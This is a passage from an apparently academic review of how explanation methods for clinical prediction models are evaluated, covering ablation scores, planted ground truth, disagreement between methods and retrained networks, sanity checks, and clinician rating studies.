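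They trained two kinds of network on each dataset and explained them with three methods, including integrated gradients and occlusion. One score measured how well the attributions located the planted pattern. The other compared how much the network's confidence fell when time steps were removed from most to least important with how much it fell when they were removed in the reverse order.

The ablation score and the score against the known answers usually favoured opposite classes. Explanations matched the known answers better for the large pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but scored better on ablation for the small pattern in six. In one case, integrated gradients had an ablation score of 0.71 for small pulses and roughly zero for large ones, although it located the large pulses better (0.28 against 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across datasets and classes, the correlation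 between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

A developer who averaged the ablation scores over all patients could easily miss this pattern. In a mortality model, the classes would be patients predicted to live and patients predicted to die, and explanations might look reliable for one class mainly because of how the ablation test works.

Ablation may not have been the score at fault. The known answer records where the experimenter put the pattern, while ablation depends on what the network uses. A network might recognise a raised level from its onset alone, and a faithful explanation would then highlight only a few steps and score badly against the known answer for missing the rest. Baer and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the raised levels and list it as a limitation. Jang and colleagues made the same defence when their own method failed to find planted inputs.

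Baer (2026) presents *xaitimesynth*, a software package for making data with planted patterns, and states the assumption behind treating a planted pattern as the true explanation. If the pattern is the only information that separates the classes, an accurate model probably relies on it. The assumption fails if the data contain an accidental shortcut, such as a difference in overall statistics between the classes.

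In their 2025 experiment, Baer and colleagues standardised the series before training. If they standardised each series separately, a raised level of height 1 covering 60 steps would shrink the background noise to 0.90 of its original size, and a level of height 2 would shrink it to 0.71. A network could then tell the classes apart from the background alone, and an explanation that highlighted the background would be faithful but would count as wrong.

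### What planted truth can settle for real patients

Artificial data with a planted signal are most useful for finding failures. If a model uses the only signal in a clean artificial series and an explanation method can't locate it, there is little reason to trust that method on intensive care records. A success is less informative, because artificial data rarely include the features that make medical records difficult, such as duplicate measurements, treatments that respond to the patient's condition and tests that doctors chose not to order.

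A network trained on artificial series may also compute its forecasts differently from one trained on patient data, so a method that explains the first correctly could still fail on the second. Glucose simulators have the same limitation, even though they supply true responses to insulin.

Planting a signal in real records is a reasonable compromise. Geiger and colleagues inserted artificial tumours into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to find them. The original scan served as an exact healthy reference, and attributions matched the tumour less well as the reference differed more from that scan. An experimenter could add an invented rule to real hospital records, for example by raising the recorded risk whenever two particular measurements were both high. This would keep the correlations and gaps of real data, but it would only test whether a method finds the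 invented rule. The basis for the model's other forecasts would remain unknown.

Planted truth also can't decide how to divide credit between inputs, as the model that returns the smaller of its two inputs showed.

### Evaluating the measures

Since the measures disagree, researchers have begun to test the measures themselves. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, show an example in which one explanation method ranked first or last of three, depending on the faithfulness measure used. They argue that nobody can directly check whether a measure captures what it is supposed to, because that would require knowing the correct explanations. Their software, MetaQuantus, instead checks whether a measure's scores change little when researchers make tiny changes to the input or the model, and a lot when the changes are severe.

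Passing these checks shows only that a measure is reliable, though a measure that fails them is hard to defend. A score for overlap with the ventricle might well stay steady under small changes and drop for random maps, but Han and Kim found that it was nearly useless for telling when VideoMAE used the ventricle.

Different measures of faithfulness often disagree, which limits the use of agreement between them as evidence. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanations for models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness measures did not correlate with the others. One of them was infidelity, which makes many small or large changes to an input and compares the effects predicted by the attributions with the actual effects. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 measures in which conflicting measures produced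 unreliable rankings. Even strong agreement could mislead, since measures that use the same replacement value would share its faults.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this disagreement isn't measurement error. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, "faithful" leaves several choices open: what the explanation is meant to show about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to testing this, and how to combine the results.

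An invented case shows why no amount of extra precision would help. A model starts at a 10% risk of death, adds 50 points if either of two duplicate blood pressure readings is low, and adds 20 if lactate is high. A patient with all three signs has a risk of 80%. One explanation names the first pressure reading and another names lactate:

| | Risk without the named input | Risk with only the named input |
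|---|---|---|
| First pressure reading | 80% | 60% |
| Lactate | 60% | 30% |

Lactate scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the predicted risk and removing one pressure reading doesn't. The pressure reading scores higher on sufficiency, because it accounts for most of the predicted risk by itself. Both measures are correct. A nurse who wants to know whether one faulty sensor could have caused the alarm needs comprehensiveness, while a doctor who wants the shortest list of findings that would justify a high risk needs sufficiency.

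Shanklin and colleagues therefore want researchers to justify a measure by how the explanation will be used. They try this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, and find that the law and the form of the notice support some choices in one bank's proposed method but leave others open. Medical researchers would need to do the same work for each kind of forecast, which current reporting makes difficult. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys, found that researchers often introduce a measure without stating which property it is meant to measure, and rarely discuss what it means when two measures disagree.

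## Stability across retrained models and explanation methods

A stability test compares explanations only with each other, so it needs no replacement value, planted signal or medical guideline. Suppose the explanation of a patient's risk names lactate today and urea after a routine retraining, although the forecast is the same. It is natural to distrust both lists, but whether that is fair depends on what changed between them. Researchers use "consistency" for three different comparisons:

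- **Similar patients:** one model and one explanation method, applied to nearly identical records.
- **Retrained models:** one patient and one method, with the same model design trained again from a new random start.
- **Different methods:** one patient and one model, explained in several ways.

Disagreement between explanation methods is easy to confuse with disagreement between models. *Explanation disagreement* usually refers to the work of Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), who compared different methods on the same model in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?* (2026) credits them for its measures of agreement between different models. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but explanations of two models may differ because the models do, which can't be the reason when two methods disagree about one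 model.

### Measuring agreement

Take two invented explanations of one patient's risk of death, in percentage points. Both add up to 30 points above the reference.

| Input | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +11 | +17 |
| Norepinephrine | +8 | −7 |
| Age | +5 | +5 |
| Urea | +3 | +12 |
| Heart rate | +2 | +2 |
| Temperature | +1 | +1 |

The top three inputs by size of attribution are lactate, norepinephrine and age in the first explanation, and lactate, urea and norepinephrine in the second. They share two of the three, so the top-3 overlap is 0.67. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared inputs by the number of inputs on either list, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. Spearman's correlation between the two full rankings is 0.83. Sign agreement, one of six measures that Krishna and colleagues defined, counts a shared top input only if it pushes the forecast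 in the same direction in both explanations. Only lactate does, so the score is 1/3, or 0.33.

Reporting only the 0.83 would hide that a drug had switched from raising the risk to lowering it. The overlap also needs to be compared with chance, since two random top-three lists drawn from six inputs share half their entries on average.

### The same patient five minutes later

Intensive care produces many nearly identical records, because a patient's data barely change in five minutes. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) used a network that forecasts circulatory failure from 231 inputs recorded every five minutes. For two patients, they compared attributions at consecutive time steps during an episode of failure. The attributions from integrated gradients, SHAP variants and ablation methods changed sharply from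 one step to the next.

This is a warning sign, but the evidence is weak. They judged the maps by eye. The forecasting task also covers only patients who are not already in failure, so training may have done little to make the network behave sensibly at the moments they chose. Several of the methods also gave most of the credit to the latest reading. Such a map changes at every step, even if the same measurement always gets the credit, because each step brings a new reading. Aligning the maps by the age of each reading would make the comparison fairer.

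Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn which values to mask and can penalize abrupt changes over time. The resulting maps may be easier to read, but their smoothness comes partly from the penalty and is weak evidence about the network.

A faithful explanation should sometimes change abruptly. The mortality scorecard by Zhu and colleagues adds 7 points once blood urea nitrogen passes 64, so patients at 64 and 65 get different explanations, and both are exact. A researcher can count a change in explanation as a fault only after showing that the model's behaviour stayed the same.

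If the same method is run twice on the same model and patient and gives different explanations, the difference is pure error. This can happen with LIME because it builds each explanation from a random sample of altered inputs. A larger sample should reduce the error. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, consider this instability a reason to limit LIME's use in high-stakes decisions.

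### A thousand networks of one design

Training a neural network starts from random weights, and different starting weights usually produce different networks. In *When Attention Fails* (2025), Yadav and Subbian trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM, a network that updates a running summary as each new set of measurements arrives. Each version started from different random weights. The two tasks were to predict death and to sort patients into severity groups.

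For individual patients, the attention weights differed significantly across the thousand versions. When plotted, the high weights did not consistently fall on the same measurements at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable as an explanation for clinical decisions based on many measurements over time, even if it improves a model's performance.

This is weaker evidence against attention if the networks were not about equally accurate, since a network that has learned nothing will have different weights. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* trained an intensive-care mortality model from several random starts. On one database, four of five runs reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but the fifth reached only 0.61. Similar failures occurred on two other databases, so it makes sense to discard failed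 runs before comparing explanations.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks on non-medical data in batches of 100. They varied the initial weights, the order of the training examples, which units were randomly switched off during training (dropout), or all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best, and compared attributions only where two networks predicted the same class. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between the networks' top-ranked inputs the most. The source of randomness mattered less on photographs.

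Explanations can also differ between models of different designs, even when their predictions nearly match. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three kinds of network to detect lung cancer in CT scans. The networks' predicted probabilities correlated at 0.99 or higher, but their LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25.

The gap between the networks' agreement on predictions and their agreement on explanations is probably exaggerated. One network classified 98.61% of scans correctly and another 93.75%, so they must have labeled at least 4.9% of scans differently, despite the near-perfect correlation. LIME's own sampling error also lowers the agreement between explanations. If two LIME runs on the same network correlated at 0.5, a correlation of 0.25 between networks would correspond to about 0.5 after correcting for the noise (0.25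 divided by 0.5). Poudel and Veksler don't report such a repeat run, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Can conflicting explanations both be right?

The argument against unstable explanations is that the same forecast for the same patient should have the same reasons. If two lists of reasons conflict, at least one must be wrong, and the doctor can't tell which.

The weak step is the assumption that both lists describe the same thing. Each describes a different network, and equally accurate networks can work differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The models in question form the Rashomon set, on which Rudin based her argument about accuracy. In symbols,

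$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le L^*+\epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models, $L(f)$ is a model's error, $L^*$ is the lowest error in the family and $\epsilon$ is the extra error allowed. The three models that fit the invented patient's records all belong to the set even with $\epsilon=0$, and their conflicting attributions are all correct.

Near-best models can differ in their forecasts as well as their explanations. Apicella and colleagues found that, on one set of photographs, at least two of the near-best networks gave different labels for up to about half of the images. An image counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so the figure overstates how often a typical pair of networks disagrees. Still, a patient could get a different forecast just because the hospital deployed a network trained from a different random start.

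Conflicting explanations are proof of a real difference between networks only with some methods. Integrated gradients, and Shapley values that reset missing inputs to reference values, depend only on a network's outputs, not on its internal structure. With the same reference values and exact calculation, these methods give identical attributions to two networks whose outputs match for every possible input. Different attributions then prove that the outputs differ for at least one input, though perhaps only for unrealistic records that the method creates. Fan and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT can give two networks different attributions even when their outputs always match.

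Wang, Song and Wang also cite work by Jain and Wallace showing that attention can change substantially while a model's predictions stay the same. For example, an LSTM's summaries at 10:00 and 11:00 may be almost identical, in which case moving attention from one to the other hardly changes the forecast. So the thousand networks may have worked differently, or they may have worked alike but placed attention on different, interchangeable moments. Changing the same inputs in each network and comparing the forecasts would help distinguish these possibilities.

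The result also doesn't rule out every use of attention, since gradient-weighted attention did well in the ablation tests by Fan and colleagues. An explanation can be faithful to each network and still vary between networks.

Equally accurate networks can rely on different inputs (the Rashomon effect), so explanations that change when a model is retrained may each describe their own network correctly. But doctors often want to learn about the patient, and for that purpose the instability is a serious problem. If half of the equally accurate networks rely on lactate and the other half on urea, doctors can't tell from the records which one matters, even if each explanation is faithful to its network.

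### When methods disagree about one model

Two explanation methods can disagree about the same model, even without retraining. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

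For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. The methods appeared to agree more on the top five inputs, but there were only seven inputs, so two random lists would share 71% of their top five on average. In 86% of a separate survey's responses about resolving disagreements, respondents either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding.

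Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed well with gradient × input. Agreement between the two pairs was poor on the tabular data because they measure different things. For example, if a model computes $2a+b$, with reference values of zero, and a patient has $a=1$ and $b=5$, the gradients are 2 and 1, so $a$ ranks first. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 2 and 5, so $b$ ranks first. The first ranking shows which input would change the forecast most per unit, and the second shows which contributed most to this forecast. A doctor choosing what to treat could reasonably want the first ranking, while one asking why an alarm went off could want the second.

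Clinical studies have since found everything from almost no agreement to a perfect match at the top of the list:

| Forecast or diagnosis | Methods compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | SHAP, LIME and permutation importance | Highest rank correlation 0.11 |
| Stage of hepatitis C | SHAP and LIME | One to four of the top five inputs |
| Heart failure | SHAP and LIME | All of the top three inputs |

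The diabetes figure comes from *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, which argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect the three methods to agree. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when an input's values are shuffled among patients, so it depends on the true outcomes, whereas SHAP and LIME depend only on the forecasts.

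*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compared five kinds of model. SHAP and LIME shared an average of 4 of the top 5 inputs for a random forest, but only 2.5 for logistic regression, the easiest of the five to understand. Disagreement between explanation methods is therefore poor evidence that a model is hard to understand.

Agreement between SHAP and LIME is also easy to overrate, because the two methods are closely related. Fan and colleagues explain that LIME produces exactly the Shapley values when the altered inputs are weighted in a particular way. Both methods can also be misled in the same way by unrealistic combinations of inputs. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* nevertheless treats their agreement as strong evidence that heart pumping function, diabetes and age are the core predictors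 regardless of method. The hepatitis study also finds one match informative, on the grounds that the two methods work in completely different ways.

Developers can train a network partly to make explanation methods agree, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). The resulting network may be easier to explain, but the agreement is then no longer an independent check on the explanations.

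### Stable because it ignores the model

An explanation method that listed lactate, age and blood pressure for every patient would be perfectly stable under retraining, and many doctors would find it plausible, but it would contain no information about the model. Some real methods come close to this.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests to expose such methods. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network learned, so a faithful explanation should change. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network, which can only memorise them. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations stayed the same as with the correct diagnoses, they couldn't have shown how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

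Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works backwards through a network, produced almost the same picture no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using a trained network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after much of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the correlation between signed attributions dropped to zero almost at once. The outline survives because the method scales each attribution by the input's distance from its reference value, regardless of the network.

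The same thing can happen with patients. If a patient's lactate is far above the reference and everything else is close to normal, lactate will often rank first even for a network with random weights. Some of the agreement between retrained networks therefore comes from the patient's data rather than from what the networks learned. A useful baseline is the agreement between a trained network and a random one. If two trained networks agree at 0.6 and a trained and a random network agree at 0.5, the trained networks agree only slightly more than the baseline.

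Later work qualified the conclusions about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the task. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. When a picture contains only one object, a map that traces its outline can look much like a map of what the network uses. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the explanations from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the other methods that leave gradients unmodified all changed when the weights were randomized.

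A method that fails this test on a suitable task is hard to defend as a way to check a model. Passing is only weak evidence for a method, because one that returned new random numbers each time would also pass. Such a method would fail any stability test, so the two kinds of test work best together.

### Explaining many good models at once

If equally accurate models have different explanations, a researcher can report the whole range. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed such a measure, model class reliance, which *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes as the variation in an input's importance across a class of models. An input that is important in every good model is probably hard to replace. If its importance ranges from zero to very high, other inputs can replace it. For the invented patient, the attribution to insulin at the large meal would range from −120 to +60 across just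 three models.

According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list every good model (the complete Rashomon set) for decision trees and additive models, but can only sample the set for neural networks. A hundred retrained networks are such a sample, and they may miss good models that the training procedure never reaches.

Apicella and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions and reporting their standard deviation, or how often each input appears among the top few. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), a study of models that predict from gene activity, recommends first checking whether the explanations cluster around a single one. Suppose half of the networks give lactate +20 and blood pressure 0, and the other half give the reverse. The average for each input is +10, with a standard deviation of 10, but no network gives either input +10. A plot of the individual attributions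 would show the two groups.

There is also a mismatch if the hospital uses only one of the networks. The range shows what the records support, but a developer investigating a false alarm needs the explanation of the network that raised it. One solution is to deploy the average forecast of all $N$ networks. With the same reference values throughout, Shapley values and integrated gradients then satisfy

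$$\phi_i\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f_n\right)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi_i(f_n)$$

The averaged attributions are now the exact attributions of the forecast that the doctor sees, so +10 each for lactate and blood pressure is now correct. They are also more stable, because averaging over 100 networks cuts the standard deviation caused by their random starts to a tenth if those starts are independent.

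Averaging can't remove an error that the networks share. If all 100 networks learned from the same confounded records that insulin goes with rising glucose, the averaged attribution to insulin will be stable and faithful to the forecast but will have the wrong sign for a patient deciding on a dose.

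## Expert review

An explanation in which insulin raises glucose can be stable across a hundred networks, but most diabetes specialists would immediately object to it. Researchers draw on this knowledge by asking clinicians to judge explanations, and clinicians do catch errors that no automatic test covers. But their ratings are much weaker evidence about what the model computed.

### Four questions that are easy to mix up

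Studies put several different questions to clinicians and often report the answers under one heading, such as "clinical validity":

- Is this explanation medically right?
- Does it name the inputs you would have used?
- Is it clear?
- Would you want to see it?

A doctor's opinion of an explanation can easily change with the question asked. If an explanation attributes a high risk of death mainly to the patient's age, a doctor may agree that age raises the risk and find the explanation clear, but say that they would have looked at lactate first. The same doctor may not want the explanation on screen, because doctors can't treat age.

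A doctor can answer all four questions without knowing anything about the model, so the answers can't show how the model works or whether an explanation is faithful to it. In the invented patient example, Model B forecasts that insulin raises glucose, but a faulty explanation method gave insulin −120, which obscured this. A clinician would probably approve of the −120 on all four questions. The correct value, +60, would fail at least the first two.

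Some researchers also ask clinicians in surveys whether an explanation improved their understanding of the model. This comes closer to measuring understanding, but it captures only whether clinicians feel they understand the model better. Researchers could test actual understanding by changing one input and asking clinicians to predict how the forecast will change.

### What a careful review would involve

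In a good protocol, the raters see the explanations in random order and don't know which method produced each one. The explanations cover wrong forecasts as well as right ones, since a method that makes every forecast look sensible is dangerous. The raters also write down which inputs they consider important before they see any explanation, because a doctor who has read that lactate drove the forecast can easily agree that lactate matters.

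The most useful addition to an expert review is a set of deliberately false explanations, such as one borrowed from another patient or a sensible list of reasons that a doctor wrote without access to the model. Suppose clinicians give the real explanations an average of 4.2 out of 5, the borrowed ones 2.0 and the doctor's lists 4.1. A researcher needs all three scores to see that these raters can tell when an explanation doesn't fit the patient but not when it doesn't fit the model.

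Several clinicians should rate each case, and the researchers should report how well they agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Two doctors who each approve 90% of explanations at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two doctors with the same approval rates agree 84% of the time, kappa is only 0.11.

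### One specialist and a log of alarms

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, discussed the clinical implications of their results with a single specialist. They studied models that used Australian hospital records to forecast whether an adult on an ordinary ward would trigger a deterioration alarm within eight hours, and whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained the forecasts with SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which works back through a neural network one neuron at a time.

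For the ward patients, the hospital's system had recorded which vital sign set off each alarm. The researchers could therefore count how often the top-ranked input matched that vital sign, which is a better test than a rating. They used only alarms that the model had correctly forecast.

| Model and method | Top input matched the alarm | Top input was administrative, such as length of stay |
|---|---|---|
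| XGBoost with SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network with SHAP | 69% | 13% |
| Neural network with Deep Taylor Decomposition | 73% | 2.7% |

When they left out the cases with an administrative input at the top, all three combinations matched the alarm 75% to 80% of the time.

The log records which vital sign later crossed its limit, but the model may have based its forecast on something else. For example, it could correctly forecast a blood pressure alarm from the fact that the patient had already been in hospital for three weeks. Leaving out such cases raises the score by removing explanations that may have been faithful. It would also help to know how often a method could match the log by always naming the most common trigger.

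Brankovic and colleagues concluded that an explanation method should guide treatment only if it meets three conditions. Sufficiently different models must agree on the important relationships, changing the inputs must change the forecast, and the changed forecasts must agree with what happens to real patients. They still thought that explanations that were right only half the time could help a doctor who knows little about a patient. That seems reasonable when the doctor is deciding what to check next, but not when choosing a drug.

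Several of the same researchers then turned these concerns into a 14-item checklist. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, ask clinicians to rate relevance, coherence and actionability on separate four-point scales, and advise against adding the three ratings into one score. A long hospital stay, for example, is relevant to the risk of deterioration, but a clinician can't do anything about it. The checklist recommends several experts and treats correctness as a separate item, measured against a known answer where one exists. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that the checklist still needs testing in clinical settings, and that no validated instrument yet covers both faithfulness and clinical relevance.

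Researchers can also claim too much after following the checklist. In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of glucose forecasts for people with diabetes, practising clinicians compared a model's decision paths with standard protocols. The paper also checked the model's thresholds, including one at a temperature of 36°C, against published research. It concludes that the patterns reflect mechanisms rather than coincidental correlations, and that this satisfies the checklist's plausibility requirement. The review can support plausibility, but it can't rule out coincidence, because a pattern that agrees with a protocol may still come from confounded records.

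### What clinicians say they want

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, ran a larger study with 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. The participants saw five artificial patients, adapted from real records, whom a neural network had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient they saw three kinds of explanation in random order:

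- Attributions, from integrated gradients.
- A counterfactual, which shows how the patient's measurements would have to differ for the risk to fall below the alarm threshold.
- A rule, which lists conditions that are enough to keep the risk high, such as a respiratory rate above 20 together with a heart rate above 92.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. They also listed the five inputs they considered most important before seeing any explanations, and could revise the list after seeing each explanation.

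| Average response | Attributions | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the model" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It helped me understand the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of important inputs | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure. The differences were small but statistically significant after adjusting for factors such as presentation order. Even the best trust score was only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. Nearly half (18 of 39) wanted to see more than one type together.

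Asking for a list beforehand was a good idea because it gave the study a measure of influence that didn't rely on self-report. But the comparison between explanation types is slightly uneven. The attribution displays named 5.6 inputs on average, while the counterfactuals named 3.8 and the rules had 3.8 conditions. An explanation that names more inputs has more chances to change a list of five.

The lists would also be a poor test of whether clinicians independently pick the inputs that the explanations mention. Participants saw only 13 of the model's 55 inputs, which Brown and colleagues had chosen because at least one explanation mentioned them. Two random lists of five inputs share 1.9 on average when drawn from those 13, compared with 0.5 when drawn from all 55. A fair comparison would need the full set of inputs, or at least some that seem important but that no explanation mentioned.

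In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany and found a clearer preference. All 15 reviewed the same case, in which a model had calculated a patient's risk of worsening heart failure from seven blood measurements. Twelve ranked a SHAP bar chart first, ahead of counterfactuals and rules. Ten said the rules had little clinical relevance.

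Ten participants said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own reasoning. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and the chart showed that it did. But two experienced cardiologists had checked the case and its explanations for plausibility before the interviews. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes the participants' agreement unsurprising.

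Nine participants also commented positively on the information the chart gave them about the forecast's accuracy. A SHAP chart contains no such information, because it would look the same whether the forecast turned out right or wrong. The model was trained on only 118 patients, and Haas and colleagues describe it as unfit for clinical use. The clinicians' comments are useful for designing a display, since several asked for normal ranges and for changes over time, but their approval is not evidence that the chart was faithful to the model.

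Explanations do not always increase clinicians' trust. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a review of ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five of them and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could increase or reduce trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were.

### Four clinicians and a language model

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* reports agreement between raters in unusual detail. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents another model's internal numbers as combinations of a few recurring patterns. In this version, each pattern involves a few measurements over particular hours, such as rising creatinine and falling urine output. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the patterns names like "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria".

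Four clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, rated 30 of these names from 1 to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. They saw the same summary that the language model had used, which gave the main measurements, the pattern's association with death and some example patients. They were therefore judging whether each name suited the summary. A name could suit it perfectly even if the pattern had no effect on the forecast.

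Pairs of clinicians agreed only modestly in their ratings of individual names, with weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, between 0.11 and 0.47. These values are low partly because the clinicians gave mostly 4s and 5s, and kappa tends to be low when ratings vary little. Some of the low ratings were still informative, because clinicians objected to names such as "Cardiogenic Shock" when the listed measurements couldn't distinguish one kind of shock from another.

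The same clinicians then compared pairs of written explanations for 50 patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both explanations in each pair, one from the named patterns and one from integrated gradients attributions. GPT-4o, a language model from another company, judged the same pairs. The table shows how often each method won and how often they tied.

| Which explanation is better at … | Majority of clinicians | GPT-4o | Kappa among clinicians | Average kappa between clinicians and GPT-4o |
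|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying clinical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Helping to decide the next step | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Representing its source analysis | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 | −0.06 | 0.08 |

The four clinicians clearly preferred the patterns for clinical concepts, both as a group and individually. But they hardly agreed on which patients' explanations were better. The paper attributes this partly to how differently they used ties. On the last question, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none. The paper adds that when two clinicians both picked a winner on clinical concepts, they agreed 68% of the time, but about 64% agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each clinician favoured the patterns.

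The paper calls the last question "faithfulness", but the raters compared each text with the attributions or patterns it was based on, so a text that accurately described a false attribution could score well. The language model also received the patient's full data each time, so it could write a sensible medical account whatever the source analysis contained. The paper acknowledges this problem.

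Further comparisons, judged only by GPT-4o, show how much the wording affected the results. With the names and descriptions removed, the patterns beat integrated gradients on clinical concepts by only 24 to 23. Integrated gradients had earlier lost 33 to 15, but won 39 to 11 with the same attributions after a language model grouped them into named concepts for each patient.

### Organ-failure scores as a stand-in for the expert

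The same study also used SOFA, the organ-failure score, as an approximate answer key. It gave each reading a severity from 0 to 1 based on SOFA's thresholds, then used the AUROC (0.5 is chance) to measure how reliably the explanation methods assigned more importance to readings that indicated organ failure than to other readings. This key is perfectly consistent and takes little effort to apply, even to thousands of patients.

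The new method's results varied widely between tasks. For one type of network, it scored 0.756 on forecasts of death in one database and 0.312 on forecasts of a long stay in another. A score of 0.312 means the method gave more credit to readings without organ failure than to readings with it. This may be a fault, or the explanations may be faithful to the model. If a model forecasts a low risk because blood pressure is normal, a correct explanation should highlight the normal blood pressure, but that would be a mistake according to the key.

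The paper describes agreement with SOFA as necessary but not sufficient for a plausible explanation, though the blood pressure example suggests that it isn't necessary. Agreement with SOFA can also conflict with ablation results. On another network, the method that agreed best with SOFA had an ablation score of 0.032, less than half the leading method's 0.071.

### How often anyone asks a clinician

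Most published explanations receive no careful expert review. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies and found that clinicians or other experts had reviewed the explanations in 28 of them. In 56 studies, someone had checked, but usually just by looking, whether the highlighted regions made anatomical sense. One study measured clinicians' trust, three assessed usability and none tested faithfulness.

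Reviews of other fields found less expert involvement. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies. Almost half of those studies didn't evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) covered 169 studies. Sixteen used an explicit explanation method, and none of these had validated its explanations comprehensively with clinicians. Two other studies compared a model's performance with that of clinicians or expert judgement, but neither explained its model.

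These figures measure slightly different things, since "review" in the dental studies could be much less demanding than the comprehensive validation that Suleiman and colleagues looked for. Still, the figures show that a published SHAP chart has usually had little or no formal scrutiny from the people meant to use it.

### What experts know that a metric doesn't

Clinicians know things about patients and hospitals that rarely appear in a dataset, such as the admissions policy that made asthma look protective among pneumonia patients. The physician who read Kamalov's dementia reports also caught errors that the automatic checker missed.

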